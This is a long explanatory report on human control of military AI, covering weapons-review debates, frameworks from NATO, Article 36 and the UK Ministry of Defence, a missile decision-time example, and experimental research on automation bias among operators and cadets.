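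### Proposals for targeting tools

The most direct way to close the gap is to widen the weapons review. The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska argued at the Asser session that states should interpret the duty to review weapons broadly enough to include decision-support systems that are critical to targeting. She said these systems are not weapons but substantially affect the means and methods of warfare, which the duty also covers.

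The ICRC took a similar view in a submission to the UN Secretary-General in April 2025. As Blanchard and Bruun summarise it, decision-support software is a "means" of warfare if it is built into a weapon platform, and a "method" if it influences how forces use weapons. The ICRC's view of reviews therefore covers more systems than its 2021 position on autonomous weapons. Its account of "methods" could even include weather forecasts, which also influence how forces use weapons. Klonowska's test is narrower, but someone would still have to decide which tools are critical. States have not yet addressed the question systematically.

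Bode focuses more on what armed forces have come to accept than on legal categories. Bode argues that decades of using air defences and loitering munitions have lowered the standard of human control without anyone deciding this. Forces kept a person in or on the loop but gave that person a task too fast or too complex to do well, and came to see this as adequate. Decision-support systems extend the problem because decisions at several stages before an attack now draw on both human judgement and software output.

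Bode first recommends that governments state what each person is there to achieve. The purpose could be to answer for the decision, correct the system's errors, act as a fail-safe, slow the process down or protect human dignity. An officer who can do one of these may be unable to do another. Governments should also map where working with AI helps or hinders human judgement, and decide openly what balance they will accept, perhaps with different thresholds for different levels of risk. Finally, they should draw more on research on human-computer interaction from other safety-critical fields.

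This approach has the advantage of applying whether or not a system counts as a weapon, but it leaves others to set the thresholds. The evidence on decision support is also thin. Bode acknowledges that most public reporting covers a few cases, chiefly the American Project Maven and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, but takes them as representative. It is hard to check whether they are, because armed forces keep most such systems secret.

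Blanchard and Bruun address the diplomatic side and set out three options for states:

- **Add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons.** Diplomats could draw on a decade of work on people and machines in targeting. But the talks' neutrality about technology could hide problems specific to AI, and separate the subject from civilian work on data and human rights. Delegates would also have to choose between a few weapon-like tools and a range of uses too wide to examine properly.
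- **Start a dedicated process.** It could use lessons from health care and policing and look beyond the rules on attacks. It would need time, money and new expertise, and a system like Patriot could end up under two sets of rules that contradict each other.
- **Take no specific approach.** States would rely on general principles for military AI. This is the most flexible option, but the results would probably be too general to reduce the particular risks of targeting tools.

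Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of these options, and that the choice will depend on political and institutional will. They recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process, build on the existing work on autonomous weapons, and fund research into issues it has not covered.

### The case against extending weapons rules

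An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the result and acts on it. The usual safeguards for weapons, such as limits on area and duration or a switch to stop the system, therefore do little to prevent harm when a decision-support system produces a list of names. The more important safeguard is that users can challenge, correct or ignore the list.

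Klonowska, who favours wider reviews, also doubts that "meaningful human control" is the right standard for this kind of software. She argues that the phrase implies a person who judges independently and stands above the machine, when in practice nobody can separate the person's influence from the machine's. She also thinks it encourages a yes-or-no answer, even though a user with five hours to consider a recommendation is in a very different position from one with a single hour. At the same session, Davison defended the emphasis on control and human agency because it connects the technology to people's legal and ethical duties in war.

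Pavlin opposed new rules more generally. He argued that regulations always have loopholes, may block development and are unlikely to guarantee ethical machines. He preferred a standard method of analysing each system, modelled on aviation, where manufacturers, authorities and airlines discuss the same problems in the same terms. He allowed that some technologies might need legal regulation. Aviation is an awkward model for an argument against rules, because its shared terms developed alongside compulsory certification.

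Decision support can also protect civilians, for example by mapping critical infrastructure, which helps planners estimate the damage from a strike more accurately. Rules written for weapons might delay such a tool needlessly. Together these arguments make a strong case against applying weapons standards to software unchanged. They are a weaker case against legal review, because reviewers can examine how users check a recommendation instead of a missile's range.

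### Information warfare and multi-domain operations

The STO has since applied the idea of human control to areas that may not involve weapons. Its symposium HFM-377 took place in Amsterdam on 21 and 22 October 2024. The papers include Kosack and Krüger (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, on resilience against information operations. According to the summary in NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, 180 people from 28 countries took part. The symposium aimed to separate the fear of "killer robots" from what it presented as the real challenges, the speed and complexity of modern war.

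The summary treats human control as essential for interpreting data and coordinating effects, which both happen well before anyone fires. Both matter in multi-domain operations, which combine action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Staff must work out the best available effect and give different commands a common picture of events. If the same software compares jamming a radar with bombing it, a framework for weapons applies only once someone has chosen to bomb it.

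Influence campaigns are even further from what the weapons frameworks cover. A symposium paper by van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025) considers using AI to defend against them on social media. It begins with the stabbing of shoppers in Sydney in April 2024, after which social media accounts falsely named a student as the attacker and a television news outlet repeated the claim. At two workshops in Australia, ten experts worked out what attackers and defenders do in an influence campaign and discussed the ethical risks.

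The researchers rated psychological manipulation by attackers as an extreme risk. They rated defenders' efforts to detect hostile accounts, ban them and remove messages as high risk, because mistakes could harm minorities most. They also rated counter-attacks meant to deter the enemy as high rather than extreme risk, although these might use the same techniques as the attackers. That distinction depends on the defender's purpose, and the law of war does not normally give one side more freedom because its cause is better. The researchers present the ratings as initial ideas for discussion.

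Van Diggelen and colleagues also observe that cognitive warfare, NATO's term for conflict over what people think and believe, is not yet tied to humanitarian law and is largely ungoverned. The rule of distinction fits it badly because a campaign may target a whole population. NATO's principles and British policy cover the software used in it, but neither was written mainly for online speech. The researchers warn that giving a person the final say doesn't guarantee control, and argue that a system's explanations should make users think critically instead of persuading them. They also ask who should be in charge. In an army the chain of command settles this, but users of a social network may not accept military control over what they read, so the researchers suggest a transparent role for elected government, or a role for users or community leaders.

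### Official statements since late 2024

International attention has moved towards decision support. SIPRI reports that the debate began to spread from autonomous weapons to targeting, planning and intelligence in 2023, and that reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine led policymakers to look closely at decision-support systems in 2025. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that AI appeared on more intergovernmental agendas in 2025, while talks on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York.

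Blanchard and Bruun cite the UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI as evidence that states agree that decision-support systems must comply with international law and that legal responsibility stays with people. Much less is settled beyond that, and when they wrote in June 2025, no multilateral forum was dedicated to regulating these systems. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organisation, calls the use of AI in decisions about force "insufficiently addressed" in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The ICRC is more specific in its April 2025 submission, identifying which tools should undergo a legal review.

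NATO's newest contribution is the HFM-330 research, which Nordic Defence Sector summarises in *NATO report on human control in military AI*. The findings describe human control as part of a complex system of people and technology, not as a simple attribute. This description suits decision support, where the quality of control depends on staffing and deadlines as much as on the software.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are reportedly already being used to plan attacks. As one example, Blanchard and Bruun cite NATO's announcement in April 2025 that it had acquired an AI-enabled warfighting system. They also describe an American start-up that advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law, to help choose munitions. NATO's principles and British policy apply to all defence AI, including language models. The weapons frameworks apply to a language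 model only if it forms part of a weapon.

Boardman and McNeish cite research by Tsamados and Taddeo that found supervisory control inadequate for the complex interactions between people and AI, especially with foundation models such as large language models. The difficulty grows with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. An agent that drafts a strike plan for an officer is decision support. If forces let it send the plan straight to an armed drone, the agent and drone together could meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system, even if nobody designed either as one.

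## What the person in charge must know and be able to do

Two lists describe in detail what the person responsible for a system must know about it and be able to do with it. The campaign group Article 36 published four key elements of human control in 2016, and the defence scientists Boardman and Butcher set out six dimensions in a 2019 paper for NATO's STO. Despite their different origins, the lists have a lot in common, including that neither specifies how much knowledge or ability the person needs.

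### The six dimensions

The table gives the dimensions much as Boardman and McNeish reproduce them. The examples in the last two columns illustrate the extremes.

| Dimension | What it measures | Very little control | A great deal of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How many of the possible courses of action the person can choose from | The software shows one target and an "accept" button | The officer can pick another target, another method or no attack |
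| Ability to affect the system | How far the person can change its behaviour, live or in advance | A munition has no settings and takes no commands after launch | The operator sets its limits beforehand and can redirect or stop it |
| Time | Whether the person can take in information, decide and act before it is too late | The weapon fires before the operator has read the alert | The officer has hours to check a recommendation |
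| Understanding of the situation | How accurate the person's picture of events is | The commander relies on yesterday's map | The commander has a live view and knows who is in the area |
| Understanding of the system | Whether the person knows its state, the source and quality of its information, and its reasons | The screen shows a score with no explanation | The analyst can trace the score to an intercepted call and knows how often such calls mislead |
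| Ability to predict | How well the person can foresee its behaviour in different conditions | Fog makes the system do something nobody expected | The crew knows beforehand how fog, jamming or decoys will affect it |

Boardman and McNeish stress that each of these is a matter of degree and can change during an operation. If an enemy jams the link to a drone, the operator can no longer redirect it and soon loses track of what is around it.

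Some of the dimensions seem similar, but one can be met without the other. An officer may be free to reject every target on a list and still have no way to recall a munition after launch. An analyst may know exactly how a tool ranks suspects without knowing who is in a suspect's house that day.

The UK Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) describes autonomous systems whose overall activity may be predictable although their individual actions may not be. For example, a commander might be sure that a swarm of drones will search a whole valley but not know which vehicle they will find first. That may be enough for a search, but it is much less satisfactory if the drones also attack what they find.

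Boardman and Butcher summarised human control as "the ability to make timely, informed choices" that influence AI-based systems and enable "the best possible operational outcomes". The working description from the later task group, HFM-330, refers to desired and undesired effects, including future ones, instead of operational outcomes.

The task group's version is better suited to questions of law. If control were judged by operational outcomes, a commander who won a battle through careless strikes could appear to have had excellent control. The reference to future effects also covers a weapon that is still searching for targets after its commander has turned to something else. But the description does not specify who decides which effects are undesired.

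### When meaningful and effective control conflict

The six dimensions apply to both meaningful control (law and ethics) and effective control (performance), but the two can require different amounts of each dimension.

Suppose an armed drone finds a truck that will reach a tunnel in 20 seconds, but the drone's operator needs a minute to find out whether the driver is a civilian. Waiting gives the operator time to make a proper legal judgment but loses the target. The drone could hit the truck in time if it fired by itself, but then nobody would have made that judgment. Giving the operator more time here improves meaningful control but reduces military effectiveness.

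The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges this conflict in its 2022 policy, warning that constant live supervision can needlessly limit what a system achieves. Its example is a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react. But the ministry also thinks forces can often gain speed and accuracy without giving AI a problematic amount of discretion, and it makes teams of people and machines its default. This is plausible when the slow part of the work is sorting data, because software can do the sorting and leave the decision to a person. Dividing the work this way doesn't help the ship, because the delay there comes from the person's decision.

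Live control is not always more ethical, either. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), a position paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes an imaginary UN compound in a country at civil war. Villagers are fleeing towards it on foot while dozens of small drones carrying grenades approach. The commander can shoot the drones down, but a drone hit above the villagers could drop its grenade on them. She launches a camera drone to locate the villagers and attacks only the drones that are clear of them.

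Then the picture on her screen disappears, although the defence system still receives the camera drone's data. She can keep firing and risk killing refugees, or stop and let the drones reach the compound, where the first refugees will soon arrive and have no immediate shelter. She chooses a third option and switches the system to fully automatic. It is designed not to attack drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator.

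Before the picture failed, her live control served both aims. Afterwards she could still fire but no longer understood the situation well enough to do so responsibly. Switching to automatic replaced her live control with a limit the designers had set earlier, and this was probably the best way to protect the refugees.

Elands and colleagues add that the operator must take over again if events go beyond what the system's model of the world covers. This is demanding because someone has to notice that the model no longer fits, and the person who takes over may have just lost the information they need.

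### Article 36's four elements

Article 36 groups the conditions for human control under four headings:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** It responds in expected ways, rarely fails, fails without causing the outcomes that its users want to avoid, and makes sense to the people who use it in practice.
- **Accurate information for the user.** This covers the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
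- **Timely human judgment and action.** There must also be a potential for timely intervention.
- **Accountability to a certain standard.** This applies to the commander and to the wider organisation that produces the technology and the information.

Most of the six dimensions have a counterpart here, but the match is rarely exact.

| Boardman and Butcher | Nearest element in Article 36 | Main difference |
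|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | None, although a person must choose to activate the weapon | Article 36 does not consider how many options the person has |
| Ability to affect the system | Potential for timely intervention | Boardman and Butcher count limits set in advance as a way to affect the system |
| Time | Timely judgment and action | Article 36 is also concerned with how old the information is |
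| Understanding of the situation | Information on the context of use | Article 36 adds the outcome that the commander wants and the ones to avoid |
| Understanding of the system | Information on the technology; transparency | Article 36 adds the physical effects of the weapon; Boardman and Butcher add the source and quality of the data |
| Ability to predict | Predictable technology | Boardman and Butcher measure the person's ability; Article 36 looks at the technology and its surroundings |
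| None | Reliable technology | Boardman and Butcher have no separate requirement for safe failure |
| None | Accountability | Boardman and Butcher describe what a person can do, not who answers for it afterwards |

Article 36 covers time more completely. An operator may have an hour to decide and still decide badly because the only picture of the area is a day old. Roff and Moyes therefore want the user to start the technology while the information behind the decision is still relevant. If the commander's aims change, they expect the system to adopt the new goal and let its user confirm that it has done so.

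They are less strict about intervention. "Timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology, the context and the harm at stake. A person, a process or another system could intervene. No human can act within a picosecond, so this wording allows an automatic cut-out, as NATO's governability principle does. In a 2017 paper on weapons reviews, Article 36 focused on people and suggested that reviewers check whether a commander can switch the system off or change its settings while it is running. Article 36 also raised the question of whether the system reports back enough for the commander to judge if it should continue, which matters for any remote operator.

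Article 36 also requires the commander to know more about the weapon itself. This includes its target profile, meaning the sensor data it treats as signs of a target, and which other objects might fit that profile. The commander also needs to know what the munition does when it hits. A large explosive charge scatters fragments over a wide radius, while some projectiles penetrate a vehicle without scattering any, so two weapons with identical software could pose very different risks to people nearby.

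Boardman and Butcher give more attention to the person. Their dimensions measure whether the user understands the information, which accuracy alone does not ensure. Freedom of choice is their most useful addition for decision-support systems. An officer may have accurate information about the three targets on a screen, and time to consider each one, but never learn that the software discarded a fourth option.

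Accountability is the largest gap in the six dimensions. An organisation that adopted only these could give an officer every means of preventing a disaster but hold nobody responsible if one occurred. Adopting only Article 36's fourth element, however, could easily create what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Boardman and McNeish use the term for a person kept in the system to absorb the blame despite having little or no power over what happens. The two lists therefore work better together.

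Neither list makes workload a separate condition. An operator may have good information and enough time to supervise one drone, then be given five more. The effect would show up under the time dimension, but not in a test with a single drone.

### What British policy means by understanding

One of the five ethical principles in Britain's 2022 policy is that AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers must build in the means for this. The UK Ministry of Defence says how much someone must understand depends on what they need to know to act ethically in their role. This may include the system's purpose, its general strengths and limits, its performance, the ways it might fail and the environments where it should not be used.

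This covers much of what Boardman and Butcher mean by understanding the system, with a clearer emphasis on failure and misuse. It also applies to people who are not among the users in either list, including suppliers, allied forces and civilians. The ministry thinks public consent and cooperation depend on some shared understanding of what its systems do, but it does not promise these groups full transparency.

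JSP 936 says that explaining how a machine learning system reached a decision can be difficult or impossible, and it emphasises performance instead. Thorough testing can show the overall level of risk, and ministry officials can then judge whether the system is safe and effective enough to use.

This approach makes sense when deciding whether to field a system but is less helpful when approving a particular attack. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95 out of 100 military vehicles and civilian trucks in tests. An officer then knows roughly how far to trust it in general, but the law requires a judgment about the particular truck on the screen, which the classifier may have misidentified.

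The directive partly addresses this problem for software that gives advice. Under it, teams should identify other sources of information so that they can understand how much the AI influences the operator's decision. An officer could also use such a source to check a single recommendation, as long as the source does not draw on the same faulty data.

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice. Teams must identify everyone who deals with the system and analyse how much understanding each group needs. They should then provide ways for each group to gain that understanding. JSP 936 therefore requires teams to work out what an operator needs to know but only recommends that they provide the means of teaching it, although the general principle that people must understand the system still applies.

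Under the 2022 policy, the designated duty holder, the official who answers for the risk, should also accept responsibility only if satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to it. In principle, this gives a named person a reason to refuse a role as a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for failures they had little control over.

The ministry has been considering an update to this policy. Its outside advisers, who include Richard Moyes of Article 36, discussed the update on 3 December 2025, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). Panel members warned that AI might leave people fewer opportunities to influence its output meaningfully, and said the ministry should emphasise ways for a person to disagree with the machine. Being able to disagree is close to what Boardman and Butcher call freedom of choice, which the principle of understanding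 does not guarantee. An officer can fully understand a recommendation and still have to fill in three forms and call headquarters to reject it, when accepting it takes one click. The panel advises the ministry but cannot change the policy itself.

### Turning the dimensions into requirements

Engineers cannot build or test a system against a phrase such as "sufficient understanding" until someone specifies what is sufficient. HFM-330 therefore drafted example requirements for each dimension, which Boardman and McNeish present as a possible basis for design and acceptance testing. All of them use the word "shall", the usual form for a binding requirement in engineering. Shortened, they are:

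| Dimension | What the draft requires for trained people | Blank to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Enough freedom to affect the system's behaviour | "[sufficient freedom of choice]" |
| Ability to affect the system | Enough functions to change its behaviour | "[sufficient functionality]" |
| Ability to affect the system | A way to limit its effects, for example by time, place or permitted action | None |
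| Time | Enough time to understand, predict, decide and act | "[sufficient time]" |
| Understanding of the situation | Information for an accurate picture of the present | "[sufficiently accurate]" |
| Understanding of the situation | Information for an accurate picture of the likely future, when the system will run unsupervised | "[sufficiently accurate]" |
| Understanding of the system | Information for an accurate picture of its state | "[sufficiently accurate]" |
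| Ability to predict | Information for predicting its behaviour in the conditions it will meet | "[sufficient accuracy]" |
| Ability to predict | Suitable training environments | None |

Seven of the nine requirements contain a blank in square brackets. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as something "unambiguous, testable or measurable", and they acknowledge that these seven are only templates by that definition. They expect each project to do its own analysis, replace the brackets with measurable criteria and add suitable tests. Many of those tests would probably have users try the system in a live or simulated setting.

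A team buying a targeting tool might, for example, replace "[sufficient time]" with a rule that nine out of ten trained officers must spot and reject a false target within three minutes. Testers could then fail a tool that did not meet the rule. But someone still has to explain why three minutes is the right limit and why it is acceptable for one officer in ten to miss the false target.

Some of the blanks also depend on things the supplier does not control. The time users have to decide depends on the enemy's speed, the number of targets and how many operators are on duty, as well as on the software. A tool could pass a simulator test with one target but leave its users far too little time in a real battle.

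The requirement about the likely future is the most ambitious in the draft. It applies when a system will act without supervision, so its users have to predict the situation it will face. This makes prior control much harder than setting a few limits, especially on land, where people move around. Experiments on supervision can show how well people perform in real time, but they show less about how well a commander can foresee the next six hours.

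### A time budget for one missile

Time is the easiest dimension to express in numbers. The example below uses assumed times for classification and interception, not data from a real ship.

A ship's radar detects a missile 20 km away, flying straight towards the ship at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in about 67 seconds (20,000 ÷ 300). In this example, the sensors and software need 15 seconds to confirm the track and classify the object as a missile. The ship must also fire at least 30 seconds before impact, so that its interceptor can reach the missile at a safe distance and the crew can fire again if it misses.

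Time left to decide = 67 − 15 − 30 = 22 seconds

The missile is 15.5 km away when the software presents its classification and 9 km away when the time to decide runs out 22 seconds later. Under the draft requirement on time, the person must use those 22 seconds to understand the situation, understand the system's state, predict what the system will do, make a decision and carry it out, which allows an average of a little over four seconds for each task.

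An alert operator on a quiet day might manage this, particularly when deciding whether to stop an engagement the ship has already prepared. The operator could check something the radar cannot show, such as whether a friendly aircraft is due from that direction, but would not have time to investigate a contact that looks unusual.

Small changes to the example can remove the decision altogether. The next table keeps the same 45 seconds for classification and interception.

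| Situation | Total warning | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s, detected at 20 km | 67 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Four such missiles at once, with one operator | 67 seconds | About 5 seconds per missile |
| One missile at 300 m/s, detected at 10 km | 33 seconds | None; 12 seconds short |
| One hypersonic missile at 1,700 m/s, detected at 20 km | 12 seconds | None; 33 seconds short |

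If the missile travels at 300 metres per second, the person has no time unless the radar detects it more than 13.5 km away. Each extra kilometre of detection range adds only 3.3 seconds. Better radar, faster software and a faster interceptor would all help, but the hypersonic missile arrives before the software has finished classifying it.

In such cases a human has to decide earlier, when the crew switches the defences to automatic. Elands and colleagues call this "human-before-the-loop" control and suggest it for saturation attacks, in which an enemy sends more weapons at once than the defenders can handle one by one. They cite the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun as a fairly predictable system for a limited setting, where a relatively simple set of rules may be enough.

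The crew may have hours to make that earlier decision, so the time dimension is no longer the problem, but the information they rely on can go out of date. A commander who switches to automatic at eight in the morning, when the sea is empty, has made an informed decision about conditions at that time, but a rescue helicopter may arrive at noon.

### How much control is enough?

Both lists largely accept that a checklist cannot settle how much control is enough. Article 36 admits that its key elements do not immediately show what is sufficient, and says that each one needs its own test. It gives the example of an attack on a group of armoured vehicles. If they are close together in an area that the commander knows, a single legal judgment may reasonably cover all of them. As the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about their surroundings, and at some point knows too little to support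 that judgment. Neither existing law nor the key elements fix that point. Roff and Moyes expect the decision on where to draw the line to be political, not purely technical.

The lists also lack a rule for combining their elements. Article 36 treats the elements as cumulative, and in 2017 it suggested that a weapon with a broad target profile might need tighter limits on area and time. This implies that strength in one element can make up for weakness in another. But an officer who understands a weapon perfectly and cannot influence it does not control it, and a good average score would hide that. Each element therefore needs a minimum, with trade-offs allowed only above it, but none of the frameworks sets these minimums.

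Even without them, a checklist can show that control is missing. In the hypersonic example there is no time for a live human decision, however a government describes the control it requires. A checklist can also show whether control has changed. If an update to a targeting tool cuts the time for review from ten minutes to two, control has become weaker in that respect, even if nobody knows whether ten minutes was enough. If the same update also gives clearer explanations, control is weaker on one dimension and stronger on another, and someone has to weigh the two.

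A universal number would be a poor solution, because twenty-two seconds may be reasonable for stopping a missile over open sea but reckless for approving a strike on a house. Boardman and McNeish conclude that no single approach to human involvement will suit every application. That justifies leaving such values unspecified in a general document, but not in the contract for a particular weapon, because its engineers and testers know what the weapon is for.

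Elands and colleagues propose that a team with the authority to decide should settle each case. The team would include lawyers, legislators, ethicists, military users, engineers and non-governmental organisations, and would examine one system in one context. They would assess the risks of unintended harm, agree on the goals and values that apply, and choose how to represent these in the system, from simple rules to a mathematical model of harm. After testing the system in many situations, for instance by simulation, they would judge whether meaningful human control exists. They would repeat this process throughout the system's life.

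This would bring more people into the decision than an internal review would, and it would make them state their values before a mission instead of leaving everything to the unit that carries it out. But Elands and colleagues acknowledge that no established body can yet judge whether such a team represents everyone it should. They expect the government would probably choose the members, so a ministry that wanted a weapon quickly could pick people likely to approve it.

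The team's main test is also whether unintended harm stays below an "acceptable level", another term that someone still has to define. But a defence system might almost never injure a bystander in simulation even though its commander could neither predict what it would do nor stop it. In Boardman and Butcher's terms, it could perform effectively without being under meaningful control.

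## How well people supervise automated systems in tests and accidents

Most frameworks for human control assume that a trained person with good information and a way to stop the system will notice its errors and intervene. Accidents and experiments only partly support this assumption. People sometimes accept bad advice from the system when they could have rejected it, and sometimes reject good advice.

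### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing all three men aboard. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its "identification friend or foe" equipment, which is meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The paper describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The established practice of favouring the automated settings also contributed.

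The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were under attack. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), they had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The crew could have held fire but had little reason to doubt the classification.

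The opposite mistake killed far more people in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Making crews more sceptical of their computers, which might have saved the Tornado, would not have saved the airliner.

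### Automation bias and lost attention

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice too much. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice despite good evidence for it.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further and calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself. In the Patriot accidents, the risk came from both the technology and its users, because the crews' trust was dangerous only when the software was wrong.

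Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) explain in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* that automation also replaces active control with passive monitoring, while still requiring the person to step in when the machine cannot handle a situation. People who only monitor tend to lose track of the situation and may not step in at all. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026) add in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* that skills decay, so someone who rarely does the job by hand may no longer do it well in an emergency.

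More accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate targeting tool may therefore make fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them.

Automation may still help tired operators. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats. Automatic cues did not improve detection when participants were alert, but detection with the cues did not get worse as participants tired. Tired participants, however, became more confident in their false alarms.

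### A survey experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on AI with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and some features partly or fully hidden.

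In most rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. The measure of background combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

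Confidence also affected how people responded to the AI. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Describing the AI as extensively tested made people more willing to follow it, but had less effect on those who distrusted AI in general.

These figures are not error rates, because changing an answer was sometimes correct. The task was also very hard for the public, who averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of how often a trained operator would miss its mistakes.

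### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

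The cadets also responded more than the public did to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not, while the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may be unreliable. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and an AI advised them in about 44% of rounds, which would be roughly 520 of the easier ones. The paper says the analysis covers only cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet it includes 516 trials, nearly as many as the estimated total with AI advice. If it also included cases where the AI and the cadet agreed, a cadet who kept a correct answer would count as having rejected correct advice. This problem would affect the finding on wrong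 advice less, because only a changed answer counts as following the AI.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the cadets' training likely helped, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice, compared with 52% for the public. They also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the public did.

### Whether people can check for themselves

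*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much higher reliance on bad advice in two simulations of drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants. In each trial, the participant saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the participant answered, a robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

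The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and the instructions had reminded them errors could kill children.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether labels in the style of object-recognition software affected the decisions of 81 trainee officers in Australia. The trainees watched video clips of a stranger near friendly soldiers, carrying either a rifle or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. The screen showed correct labels, wrong labels or none. Neither correct nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference,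 although a study of this size could have missed a small effect.

The trainees may have ignored the labels, while Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot, because the trainees could see the rifle or camera for themselves. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees ignored the labels partly because they had heard that some might be wrong, but this is a less likely reason for the difference, since Holbrook's participants had a similar warning and still deferred. An officer reviewing a name that software has drawn from thousands of phone records is in a position more like that of Holbrook's participants.

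People can follow a wrong suggestion even when they can see the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Rating a mammogram takes more interpretation than recognising a rifle, so a suggestion has more room to influence the result.

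Pearson and colleagues, who include a researcher at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones and gave them guidance that was wrong half the time. In an earlier experiment, people without guidance had classified about 27 of every 40 faces correctly. Correct guidance raised this to about 30 and wrong guidance lowered it to about 23, so the guidance gave no overall benefit. People who said they always used the guidance did worse than the others. Telling people the guidance came from an AI rather than from humans made no significant difference.

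### Time pressure

Some frameworks require that people have enough time to make a decision, but this requirement has less experimental support than one might expect. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people received automated advice on assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions. Those with 12 seconds to decide caught fewer of the system's errors than those with 25 seconds.

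*Split-Second Decisions* found a different result among military cadets and officers who played drone operators. AI support made them more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, including some obviously wrong ones, but time pressure did not increase the effect.

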